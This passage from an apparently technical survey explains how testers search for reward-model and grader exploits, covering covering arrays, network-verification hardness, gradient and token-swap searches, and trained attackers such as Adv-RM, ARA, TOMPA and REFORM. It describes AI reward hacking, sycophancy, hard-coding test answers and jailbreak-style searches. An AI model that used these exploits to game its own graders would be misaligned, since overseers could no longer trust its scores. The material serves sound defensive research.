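When each setting has only a few possible values, a tester can cover every combination of values for any two settings in relatively few runs. For example, four features of a coding task might tempt an agent to cheat: the agent can edit the tests, an answer file is readable, a test contradicts the instructions, and the time limit is short. Each feature is either present or absent, so trying every combination takes 16 runs, but five well-chosen runs include every combination of values for every pair of features.

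| Run | Editable tests | Readable answers | Contradictory test | Short time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Runs 3 and 5 would expose an agent that cheats only when it can edit the tests and one of the tests contradicts the instructions. Run 3 would also expose an agent that edits tests only when there is no answer file to read. A table like this is called a covering array, and it saves more runs as the number of features grows. With ten yes-or-no features, six runs cover every pair of settings, while covering every combination takes 1,024.

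The same idea works for reward weights. Two weights with nine values each have 81 combinations, so covering every combination for every pair of weights takes at least 81 reward functions. A standard construction reaches this minimum for up to ten weights, while the full grid for ten weights has 3.5 billion reward functions. Training ten deep-learning agents on each of the 81 would take 2 to 6 machine-days at Booth and colleagues' speeds.

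This guarantee covers only the combinations in the array. In the coding example, an agent that cheats only when it can edit the tests, has no answers to read, and finds no contradiction would pass all five runs. Covering every combination of three features takes eight runs. Another feature can hide a fault. If a short time limit stops an agent before it edits the tests, the cheating shows up only in run 5, not in run 3. Agents that behave differently from one run to the next need several attempts at each row. Once a run fails, the tester has to change one feature at a time to find which ones caused the failure.

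Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo's *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004) provides evidence from several kinds of ordinary software that failures usually come from combinations of relatively few conditions. This is encouraging for testing an agent's surroundings, where a tester can list the conditions in advance, but less so for testing text. An exploit that consists of ten particular tokens is an interaction of ten factors, each with 256,000 possible values.

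### Limits on queries and limits on computation

The query bounds so far assume a tester who sees only scores. A tester who knows more about the proxy can need far fewer queries. For example, a proxy might score an output by adding up the weights of the features it has, out of 100 possible features. These features have about $10^{30}$ combinations, but a tester who knows that the score is a sum needs only 101 queries, one with no features and one for each feature alone. A tester who can read the weights needs none, because the highest-scoring output has exactly the features with positive weights.

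Neural networks are more complicated than sums, so the optimum can't be read directly from the weights and has to be computed. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) analyse networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise, in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*. Such a network divides the input space into regions and is linear inside each one. A computer can quickly find the highest output in any single region, so it can find the overall maximum by checking every region.

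The number of regions makes this slow. A network with one hidden layer of 100 units has at most 5,051 regions if it has two inputs, and at most about 19 trillion if it has ten. With $n$ units in each hidden layer, $d$ inputs and $\ell$ layers including the output, the number can grow as $n^{(\ell-1)d}$.

Froese and colleagues proved that no method can be fast on every network unless P = NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class for which a computer can check a proposed "yes" answer in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would give one for every problem in NP. Deciding whether a ReLU network's output is ever positive is NP-hard, even with a single input if the network is deep. Approximating the output's maximum to within any fixed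 factor is also NP-hard, as is computing the network's Lipschitz constant. A tester with access to the weights therefore has no generally fast way to find the exact $L$ that the smoothness bound needs.

Nobody has proved that P and NP are different, although most theorists believe they are. NP-hardness also concerns the worst case, so particular networks can be easy.

### What the refutation of ETH changes

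Froese and colleagues also concluded that enumerating regions is "essentially optimal", but this depended on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). ETH concerns 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of $n$ variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving up to three variables. It asserts that for some constant $c > 0$, no algorithm can solve every case in time $2^{cn}$. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *Computational Complexity*, their blog, reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had proved ETH false. Anthropic published a separate refutation. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time of the new algorithms as

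$$2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}.$$

The exponent grows slightly more slowly than $n$, which is enough to refute ETH. The running time is still far from polynomial, so P versus NP remains open, and verifying ReLU networks is still NP-hard. However, the claim that enumeration is essentially optimal is no longer supported.

Part of that claim still holds under a weaker assumption. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, examines which results based on ETH remain if one assumes only that finding $k$ mutually connected points in a network of $n$ points takes more than $F(k)\,n^c$ steps, for any computable function $F$ and fixed power $c$. The refutation of ETH doesn't contradict this assumption. Froese and colleagues' reductions connect this problem to verification, with the number of inputs growing in proportion to $k$. The exponent on the network's size in the running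 time must therefore still increase with the number of inputs. ETH implied that this increase must be proportional, whereas the weaker assumption would allow it to be much slower.

Other assumptions could restore more. Molter describes Stefan Szeider's proposal to assume directly that a grid version of the same problem is hard. This would again rule out any power that grows more slowly than $k$ and, through the same reductions, should restore the lost result for verification. Brunner and colleagues recommend returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis of 1990, which rules out only larger savings, such as reducing $n$ in the exponent to $n^{0.99}$. They show that many bounds based on ETH still hold under this hypothesis, with a slightly smaller exponent.

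The new algorithms won't help verify real networks. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) calculated the problem size at which Anthropic's algorithm would overtake the best existing methods. After several improvements, the crossover for counting solutions is at about $2^{420}$ conditions when there are as many conditions as variables. That is more than $10^{126}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is $2^{8.6\text{ billion}}$ variables. Majdoddin also proved that, under a simplified model of the running time, no algorithm in a broad class that includes this one can beat the existing methods below about $2^{6000}$ variables.

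Query bounds don't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). A tester who has made too few tests can't rule out the hidden pyramid, however fast their computer is, and this would hold even if P = NP.

### Settling for a bound

Froese and colleagues list several practical methods that avoid the exact calculation. One of the simplest, interval bound propagation, starts with the range of values each input can take and works out the range of every unit, layer by layer. This gives a guaranteed upper limit on the output and takes little more computation than running the network.

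The limit from interval propagation can be much too high, because the method ignores how the outputs of different units are related. Suppose two units both output $x$, where $x$ is between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval propagation treats the two outputs as independent, so its upper limit is 1. Such errors can accumulate over many layers.

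A tester who could calculate the exact maximum would still need a reference judgement to decide whether the highest-scoring output was gaming. Verification can prove that no input in a given range scores above 5, because that property is easy to write down. Proving that no fabricated proof scores above 5 would require a mathematical definition of a fabricated proof, and a designer who had a usable definition could have included it in the proxy.

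## Following gradients to high-scoring failures

Proving an upper limit on a score doesn't give the tester a failure to look at. Gradient search does. The tester starts from any output, makes a small change that raises the score, and repeats. If the proxy is a neural network, the tester can calculate which change to make. The gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, showing how fast the score rises as that number increases. For an input $x$ with proxy score $r(x)$, each step is

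$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \eta\,\nabla r(x),$$

where $\nabla r(x)$ is the gradient and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

A tester who could see only scores would have to nudge one number at a time to estimate the slopes, which takes 10,001 evaluations for an input of 10,000 numbers. Backpropagation, the procedure researchers use to compute gradients when training neural networks, finds all 10,000 slopes with as much computation as a few evaluations. A climb of 1,000 steps therefore takes as much computation as a few thousand evaluations, however many points the space contains.

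A climb ends at a local optimum, a point that no small change improves, even though there may be much higher peaks elsewhere. Suppose an exploit depends on ten settings, and its peak covers a tenth of each setting's range while the slopes leading up to it cover half. A random test has a one in 10 billion chance of hitting the peak, but a random starting point has a one in 1,024 chance of being on the slopes. Climbing therefore needs far fewer attempts than random testing, but the number of starts needed still doubles with each extra setting.

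Gradients also don't help rule out a narrow pyramid in an otherwise flat landscape. Every score and every slope is zero away from the pyramid, so the exponential bound on the number of tests still applies to a tester with gradients.

### Synthesising behaviour with ReQueST

To use gradients on an agent's behaviour, a tester needs to know how a small change in an action would affect everything that follows. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, trained neural networks to predict this. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

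1. Collect data by acting at random in the environment, and train a generative model that predicts what happens next and how plausible any trajectory is.
2. Train a reward model on a few labelled demonstrations. It consists of four networks that classify each moment as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. Use gradients to synthesise four kinds of trajectory: ones that maximise predicted reward, minimise it, make the four networks disagree as much as possible, or differ as much as possible from earlier examples.
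4. Ask a person to label these trajectories, retrain the reward model, and return to step 3 until the person is satisfied.

The reward-maximising trajectories directly test for gaming because they show a person which behaviour the reward model scores highest. If that behaviour is bad, the person's label reveals the fault in the reward model and helps to correct it.

In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal on a square map while avoiding a trap. The demonstrations moved up and to the right until they reached the goal, and the first reward model extrapolated high rewards to the states beyond it. The first reward-maximising queries landed in the far corner. After the user labelled that corner neutral, the queries moved inside the goal. The final reward model correctly classified every unsafe state, and the agent never entered the trap. Two comparison methods, which collected labels by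 running agents in the training environment, never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75 percent of the time.

The "users" in these experiments were programs that knew the true reward. Reddy and colleagues also designed the map task to favour synthetic queries by starting agents far from the trap in training and close to it in the test. When the test used the training environment, ReQueST did no better than the simpler methods. Leaving out the reward-maximising queries didn't hurt performance on the map, so the other three kinds could apparently make up for them. In a car-racing game, leaving out the reward-minimising queries hurt performance most, because they supplied most of the examples of leaving the road.

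Each synthesised trajectory $\tau$ maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

where $J$ is one of the four goals, $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's plausibility under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how much plausibility matters. On the map, $\lambda = 0$ worked best, since the agent needed to learn about places it had never visited. In the racing game, unconstrained search produced images too strange for a person to label. Even a high $\lambda$ did not fix this, so the researchers started each trajectory from a real state and let the generative model produce the rest.

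Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, repeated the approach with real people. Their agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the environment model. They then spent 10 hours watching short videos and drawing curves to show how good each moment was. The first 500 curves rated random behaviour, and the other 200 rated trajectories that the researchers had synthesised to maximise or minimise predicted reward.

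Contractors drew rewards that rose as the agent approached an apple. Rahtz and colleagues realised that an agent could maximise this proxy by walking up to an apple and standing there, so they added a large bonus for eating it. The agent trained with ReQueST ate two apples per episode on average. A standard reinforcement learning agent ate all three, but fell off the edge over 900 times while learning. ReQueST led to between 3 and 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, even counting the contractors' own falls.

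In a second arena, the distance between two blocks determined the standard agent's reward. That agent pushed the blocks apart and largely ignored the apples. Only the ReQueST agent, whose reward came from human judgements, could do the task.

### Swapping tokens

Text is harder to search this way, because there is no token halfway between "love" and "hope". A language model does represent each token as a list of numbers, but following the gradient from one token usually leads to numbers that match no other token. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) search avoids this by using the gradient only to decide which swaps are worth trying. As *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (2025) describes it, the search starts with any string and repeats three steps:

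1. Compute the gradient with respect to the token at each position.
2. For each position, shortlist the replacements that the gradient predicts will help most.
3. Run the model on these candidates and keep the best string.

If $g_{i,v}$ is the slope of the score for token $v$ at position $i$, replacing token $u$ with $v$ should change the score by about $g_{i,v} - g_{i,u}$. This is only a prediction, because the gradient describes tiny changes and swapping a token is a large one, so the third step is necessary.

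With a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, there are about $10^{108}$ possible 20-token replies. Each reply has about 5 million possible single-token swaps, and the tester can rank them all with one gradient. If the tester then scores the best 500 at each step, a 1,000-step search scores half a million replies. At 10,000 replies a second, this takes 50 seconds, plus the time to compute 1,000 gradients.

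Researchers first used GCG, a gradient-based search method, to find strings that make chat models ignore their safety training. Christian and colleagues adapted it to search for replies that a reward model scores very high or very low. They ran it on the smallest of their ten models, which has 2 billion parameters. That model's highest-scoring one-token answer to the "greatest thing ever" question was "LOVE", at 4.6. GCG found "\*\* LIFE.", which scored 9.4, and "\*\* LOVE \*\*", which scored 9.0. Two asterisks mark bold type in many chat interfaces, so the formatting may be raising the scores.

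Longer searches produced ungrammatical strings. For "What is the best thing ever?", a string that scored 9.7 began "Ultimate answer & undervalued" and ended "imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!". For the worst thing ever, a string that scored 7.5 included "This famous response WINS!" Replies that called the question subjective scored well on both questions, while meaningless fragments of code scored as low as −17. The word "Jews" appeared in some of the lowest-scoring short replies to both the "greatest" and "worst" questions, which suggests that the low scores for identity groups extend beyond one-word answers.

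These results show that the model gives bad writing high scores, but not that it scores bad writing above good writing. Showing that requires the scores of good answers of similar length. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, made this comparison on a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark. Using only the reward model's scores, not its gradients, they trained a language model whose output passed through a fixed scrambling of the vocabulary. The resulting gibberish averaged 43.8 points, compared with 17.5 for answers by OpenAI's GPT-5, and all 800 samples scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Random tokens averaged −3.4 and never outscored GPT-5's answers. The reward model therefore doesn't overrate all nonsense, and a test that sampled only random strings would have missed this failure.

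### Reward models that check reasoning

Process reward models score every step of a solution instead of only the result. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested three of these models on mathematics, applying increasing pressure in three stages. Two were Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, which estimate the chance that a solution will succeed. The third was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that looks for the first wrong step, so the researchers took its lowest step score as the score for the whole solution. All scores run from 0 to 1.

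In the first stage, they edited existing solutions without any optimisation. Rewording a solution changed its score by less than 0.1 in most cases. Inserting a false assumption lowered the score the Qwen model gave by 0.78 on average, but lowered the larger Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question lowered the Qwen model's average score by just 0.07, although no one can tell whether a solution is right without knowing the question.

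In the second stage, the researchers used gradients to search for up to 100 tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions when the same tokens were added to each. The solutions were to problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Each added position began as a mixture of every token in the vocabulary, which can change smoothly, and a growing penalty pushed each mixture towards a single token. They used this method instead of GCG. They then added the same tokens to eight solutions to problems from the 2025 examination, which the search had not used.

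| Model | 2024 solutions, without → with 100 tokens | 2025 solutions, without → with 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.24 → 0.95 | 0.31 → 0.92 |
| Skywork 7B | 0.29 → 0.35 | 0.32 → 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.66 → 0.44 | 0.29 → 0.25 |

For the smallest model, the search found an exploit that also worked on new problems. The exploit was fairly stable, since scores stayed high when the researchers perturbed the tokens. The small changes for the larger Skywork model could be noise, because each set had only eight solutions.

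In the third stage, the researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model by reinforcement learning to maximise these scores. With the smaller Skywork model as the reward, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3 to 4 percent. With the Qwen model, the score reached the maximum of 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The trained model had learned to reply to every problem with a single sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. The reward model did not penalise this sentence because it contains no mistakes.

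A tester who stopped at the second stage would have judged the Qwen model the most robust of the three. The gradient search missed the model's exploit because the researchers had allowed the search only to add text to a flawed solution, so the flawed step remained and kept the minimum score low. The trained model, however, could leave out the solution. Whether a gradient search finds an exploit therefore depends on which changes it allows, as well as on how well it raises the score.

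To find out what the Skywork-trained model had learned, Tiwari and colleagues reworded its solutions to the 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472, while the original model's solutions averaged 0.246. Style therefore accounted for

$$\frac{0.641 - 0.472}{0.641 - 0.246} \approx 43\%$$

of the gain. The other 57 percent survived rewording, but that doesn't mean it came from better reasoning, because a model can also learn to write elaborate wrong solutions. AIME problems are very hard for such a small model, so its low accuracy alone is unsurprising. The reward model's fault is that it gave these wrong solutions high scores.

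### Would a trained model write gibberish?

The main objection to gradient search is that it finds strings no trained model would produce. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) explains that the search usually produces gibberish because fluent text is a tiny part of the space of possible strings and nothing in the search favours it. If designers penalise a model for diverging from its starting point, they may never see these strings in practice.

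How much protection the penalty gives depends on its strength. Suppose training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model. The best possible policy then multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. If an exploit had probability $q$ under the starting model and scores $\Delta$ points above that model's average, its new probability is at most

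$$q\,e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

The exploit can become common only if $\Delta$ is at least about $\beta \ln(1/q)$. The best string in Kwa and colleagues' token search scored 1.9 points above average, and its $\ln(1/q)$ was about 1,340. It could therefore become common only if $\beta$ were below roughly 0.0014. With $\beta = 0.01$, its probability could not exceed $e^{-1149}$.

A fluent exploit is much harder to rule out. If the starting model gives an empty but harmless-sounding reply once in 1,000 attempts, $\ln(1/q)$ is only 6.9. If that reply leads by half a point, the bound stops ruling it out once $\beta$ falls below 0.07, a threshold about 50 times the one for the gibberish. The Qwen model's exploit was of this kind, since a chat model might well open a solution with that sentence and would only have to learn to stop there.

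The objection therefore holds for long, improbable strings with modest scores when training has a real divergence penalty. It is much weaker in other cases:

- Designers train without a penalty, or with a very small one. The policy still has to find the exploit by trial and error, but a series of small improvements may lead there.
- The exploit's score is so high that it outweighs the penalty. Proxies with heavy-tailed errors can produce such scores.
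- The text doesn't come from the trained model. Someone who can submit answers directly to an automatic grader can submit gibberish.
- The gibberish contains something that also works in fluent text.

The fourth case may be common. Tiwari and colleagues' best strings for the small Skywork model consisted mostly of formatting and words such as "Therefore" and "Thus", which any model could add to a wrong solution. *ADAPT* (2026) used GCG to find prompts that strongly activate chosen features inside a language model. Prompts with stronger activation were easier for people to interpret (correlation 0.65), even though the search did not encourage fluency. To find out what a strange string shares with ordinary text, a tester can move pieces of it into fluent answers and score those answers again.

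The tester can also add fluency to the search, by maximising

$$r(x) + \lambda \log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability of the text under a language model. This has the same form as ReQueST's objective. If $p$ is the starting model and $\lambda$ equals the training penalty $\beta$, the highest-scoring text is the single most likely output of the best penalised policy. This gives the tester a principled choice of $\lambda$ when the designers have already fixed $\beta$. The single most likely output can still be untypical, because thousands of less likely outputs may share an exploit and together be far more common.

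*Prompts have evil twins* (2023) searches for strings that have the same effect as a given prompt, and reports that a stronger fluency penalty made the strings more readable but worse at reproducing the effect. *Fluent dreaming for language models* reports that the best value of $\lambda$ varies widely with the target, so its method keeps a population of candidates and records the highest score found at each level of fluency. For a reward model, a curve of these scores against fluency would show how high the score can go in text that a person could mistake for an answer. Attackers that learn a policy can be constrained in the same way. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), a KL penalty keeps the exploit-seeking model's output within plausible language.

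### When there is no slope to follow

Many proxies, including test suites and video games, have no usable gradient. Reddy and colleagues suggest gradient-free optimisation when a simulator isn't differentiable. This means trying changes and keeping those that help, which requires many more queries than following a gradient.

Testers can instead train a neural network to imitate the grader and follow the network's gradient. The search will exploit the imitation's mistakes as readily as the grader's, so testers have to run every result through the real grader to rule out exploits that work only on the imitation.

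A differentiable proxy can still be flat over large areas. Rahtz and colleagues also tried labels that marked only the moment of eating an apple. Agents trained this way barely managed one apple per episode, mainly because only about 10 of the 500 random trajectories contained an example. The researchers suspected that such sparse rewards would also make trajectory search harder, since only a large and very specific change to the actions would affect the score. Their reward models for this version were too poor to test this.

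Scores that end in a probability have a flat region at each end. A network usually produces such a score by computing an unbounded number $z$ and squashing it into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad \frac{ds}{dz} = s(1-s).$$

The slope is 0.25 at a score of 0.5 but only about 0.001 at a score of 0.001, so a search that starts from a very bad output barely moves. Searching on $z$ avoids this without changing which outputs score highest.

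A partial exploit can also give little sign that the full one would score highly. Zhang and colleagues truncated some of their gibberish and rescored it. The first 1,792 tokens averaged about 7 points, well below the GPT-5 answers, but the full 2,048 tokens averaged over 30. A search that built the string piece by piece might have stopped long before the end.

Where a search starts also affects what it finds. Christian and colleagues began one search from a row of x's and another from a statement that there is no objectively best thing. The first ended in praise of authentic love, which scored 9.7, and the second in a claim that the best thing is subjective, which scored 9.3. GCG only swaps tokens, so the starting string fixes the length. A tester should therefore run searches from several lengths and several kinds of text, including ordinary good answers, ordinary bad ones and very short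 replies. Known exploits are useful starting points too. After designers retrain a reward model to reject one, a search from the old string can show whether a few swaps restore its score.

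## Training attackers against the reward

Testers can use reinforcement learning to train a language model to find exploits. This attacker writes replies and receives a reward based on the grader's scores, so it doesn't need the grader's weights or gradients, as a gradient search over tokens does. Once trained, it can write as many examples as a tester wants, including for new prompts, while a gradient search produces one string at a time. The attacker usually starts as an ordinary chat model, so its exploits can stay fluent.

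By 2018, researchers were already making neural networks more robust by training them on slightly altered inputs that had fooled them, but it was unclear which alterations should count in general. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed training agents to look directly for weaknesses in a reward model, much as a red team looks for ways to attack an organisation. A user would then review the failures and add them to the reward model's training data. Leike and colleagues warned that this might require more human feedback than anyone could feasibly provide.

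A high score alone is a poor reward for an attacker, because the attacker may earn it by writing good replies. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested this by training a policy against a reward model for three times the training length that gave the best results. The policy fooled the reward model on only about 8 percent of test prompts. Many of its other replies were good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. An attacker therefore needs a substitute for the reference judgement during the search, and the four methods below differ mainly in how they supply one.

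### Disagreement between reward models

Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model. For a prompt $x$ and reply $y$, the attacker's reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_1(x,y) - \lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y) > T(x),\\ R_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

$R_1$ is the score from the target and $R_2$ is the score from the second model, both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. $T(x)$ is the target's average score for ordinary replies to the prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a reply scoring below $T(x)$ always gets a lower reward than one scoring above it. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12 for $\lambda$.

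Some made-up scores show why the method needs both the threshold and a large $\lambda$.

| Reply | $R_1$ | $R_2$ | $R_1 - R_2$ | $R_1 - 10R_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, but the target overrates it | 4 | 1 | 3 | −6 |
| Bad, but the target scores it above average | 0.5 | −2 | 2.5 | 20.5 |
| Terrible, and both models give it a low score | −1 | −4 | 3 | 39 |

Only the second reply is a useful find. A threshold of 0 excludes the third, and a $\lambda$ of 10 then puts the second well ahead of the first. The researchers tested the threshold and the weighting using a larger "gold" reward model as the reference judge. An attack succeeded if the target scored the reply above average while the gold model scored it about two standard deviations below. The full method succeeded on 93 percent of training prompts. With equal weights on the two models it succeeded on 16 percent, and without the threshold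 it never succeeded.

Disagreement between the reward models predicted low quality only when it was large. Its correlation with the gold score was −0.05 among ordinary replies and −0.70 among the attacker's replies. Adv-RM therefore keeps only the attacker's replies with unusually large disagreement.

The researchers then used an 8-billion-parameter attacker against three leading reward models. Four people and two judge models compared the attacker's replies with ordinary ones. The table shows how often each preferred the ordinary reply even though the reward model had scored the attacker's reply higher.

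| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B | What the attacker exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% | Leaving out punctuation |

Human judges found that replacing words with synonyms and overoptimising the target each succeeded at most 24 percent of the time. They judged only 50 replies per method, so these figures are approximate. Llama 405B, also used as a judge, missed most of the successful attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model, perhaps because both are built on Llama and share some mistakes. A tester who relied on Llama 405B alone would have thought the smaller model fairly robust.

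Adv-RM cannot reward an exploit that both reward models overrate. For example, Eisenstein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models overrated lists. If a bad list scores 2 on both models and $\lambda = 10$, the attacker's reward is $2 - 10 \times 2 = -18$, so training steers the attacker away from a real flaw.

### A detector inside the reward model

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* describes ARA, which replaces the second reward model with a detector. The detector is a small neural network that takes as input the target's activations, the internal numbers the target computes just before it produces a score. The attacker's reward is the target's score minus a penalty for diverging from the attacker's starting model. The attacker also loses reward when the detector classifies a reply as an exploit, which pushes it towards new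 exploits.

The detector learns from examples of both kinds of reply. The genuine ones are replies that people preferred in the reward model's training data. The exploits come from the attacker, but some of its high-scoring replies may be good, so ARA selects the most suspicious ones with the score

$$S = (1 - C)\,G.$$

$G$ is the amount by which the attacker's reply outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected replies. $C$ compares two directions in activation space, from the rejected reply to the preferred one and from the rejected reply to the attacker's. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the rejected reply scores 1, the preferred reply 2 and the attacker's reply 4, then $G = 2$. With $C = 0.9$, the attacker's reply seems to score highly for the usual reasons, and $S$ is only 0.2. With $C = 0.2$, $S$ is 1.6.

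The researchers tested the detector on 500 genuine replies and 500 exploits, all of which the reward model had scored highly. The genuine replies averaged 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, so the reward model's scores were almost useless for telling them apart. The detector's average confidence that a reply was genuine was 0.89 for the genuine replies and 0.21 for the exploits.

They then froze the detector and used it to train new policies, multiplying each reward by $A^{\gamma}$, where $A$ is the detector's confidence that the reply is genuine. With $\gamma = 2$, a reply with $A = 0.9$ keeps 81 percent of its reward and one with $A = 0.25$ keeps about 6 percent. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy means abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming means exploiting visible tests, for example by hard-coding their answers.

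| Training | Sycophancy | Average length (tokens) | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| With a divergence penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained with Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on ARA's exploits | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
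| ARA's detector | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The detector reduced all three kinds of gaming the most, with little or no loss of usefulness. Helpfulness was 78.6, compared with 79.2 after ordinary reinforcement learning, and the share of programs that passed held-out tests rose from 37.1 to 38.4 percent. Two other language models showed the same pattern.

Retraining the reward model on the same attacker's exploits worked less well than using the detector. The researchers argue that a policy can eventually get round a one-time repair, while the detector checks every reply during training. But the detector was frozen too, and a retrained reward model also scores every reply. The detector may instead have worked better because it was a separate network trained only to recognise exploits.

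ARA needs access to the reward model's internals. It can also miss exploits that raise the score in the same direction as good replies do, as well as flaws in the preference data. If the people who labelled the data preferred flattering replies, the detector would learn to treat flattery as genuine.

### Leaving readable language

TOMPA, the method Zhang and colleagues used to produce the high-scoring gibberish described earlier, needs neither a second model nor a detector. It scrambles the attacker's tokens before they reach the reward model, so fluent writing becomes nonsense and almost any high score is an error. The attacker can therefore train on the score alone, without a divergence penalty.

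Zhang and colleagues also tried a version without the random shuffle. They took the token numbers written by a Qwen model and looked them up in the vocabulary of a Llama reward model, where the same numbers stand for different text. Of the resulting replies, 97.6 percent scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. On a reward model built on Qwen, the success rate was 93 percent with the shuffle and 98 percent without it.

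Before training, the shuffled replies averaged −18 points and only about 1 percent scored above GPT-5's answers, compared with all of them after training. The shuffling therefore gave the attacker nonsense to start from, and it learned the exploit through reinforcement learning.

TOMPA is unsuited to finding exploits such as flattery or false confidence, which depend on readable text.

### Guiding generation with the reward model

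Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, find failures without training an attacker by reinforcement learning. Their method, REFORM, first trains a policy on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write the kind of reply people reject. The reward model then steers this policy towards high scores. At each position $i$, the method takes the policy's five likeliest next tokens and picks the token $v$ that maximises

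$$r(x, y_{<i}, v) + \alpha \log \pi_{-}(v \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the reply so far, $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{-}$ is the reversed policy and $\alpha$ sets how much fluency matters. A 200-token reply takes 1,000 scores. The reward model normally scores complete replies, so its scores for partial ones are only a rough guide.

A similar search steers a policy trained on the normal labels towards low scores instead. This finds good replies that the reward model underrates, which an attacker steered only towards high scores would miss. Underrating good replies can push a policy away from good behaviour, although it isn't gaming.

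REFORM uses the policy as its reference for judging replies, assuming that the normal policy writes good ones and the reversed policy writes bad ones. Pathmanathan and Huang checked this assumption by having Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 rate how harmful the replies were, but one of their examples suggests that it is sometimes doubtful. The request was for help with a cyberattack on a financial institution, and both replies in the original data gave that help. A garbled refusal scored −1.2, below the rejected reply's 2.1. The low score may be due less to the odd spelling than to training data that favoured helping.

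REFORM can miss any exploit that requires an unlikely token. When it considered ten or more tokens at each step, it found more bad replies that were scored too highly, but those replies were less readable.

### Exploits that attackers miss

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can only learn from exploits that it happens to try. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured how much this matters when a language model acts as the judge of mathematical answers. They studied 14 patterns that can fool such judges, including a lone opening brace and the words "Thought process:". For each pattern they calculated its exposure, the expected number of times per training step that the policy writes it and the judge accepts it:

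$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times f.$$

A pattern's exposure is $Npf$, where $N$ is the number of replies per step, $p$ is the chance that the starting policy writes the pattern, and $f$ is the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 replies per step, a pattern that the policy writes 2 percent of the time and the judge accepts 60 percent of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. If the policy writes a pattern only 0.5 percent of the time and the judge accepts it 90 percent of the time, the exposure is about 1.2. The policy is likely to exploit the first pattern sooner, even though the judge accepts it less often.

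Exploitation occurred in 12 of Lyu and colleagues' 36 main runs. The pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12, while the one the judge accepted most often came first in only six. These runs were somewhat artificial. The unmodified policy produced the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 replies, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on examples of them. Three comparison runs without this fine-tuning showed no exploitation in 300 steps, even though the judge had the same flaws.

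Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems. The training method compares each reply with seven others to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Most replies to an easy problem earn the reward anyway, so an exploit there scores little above the average. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit may be the only reply rewarded, and its effect on training was about 2.6 times as large.

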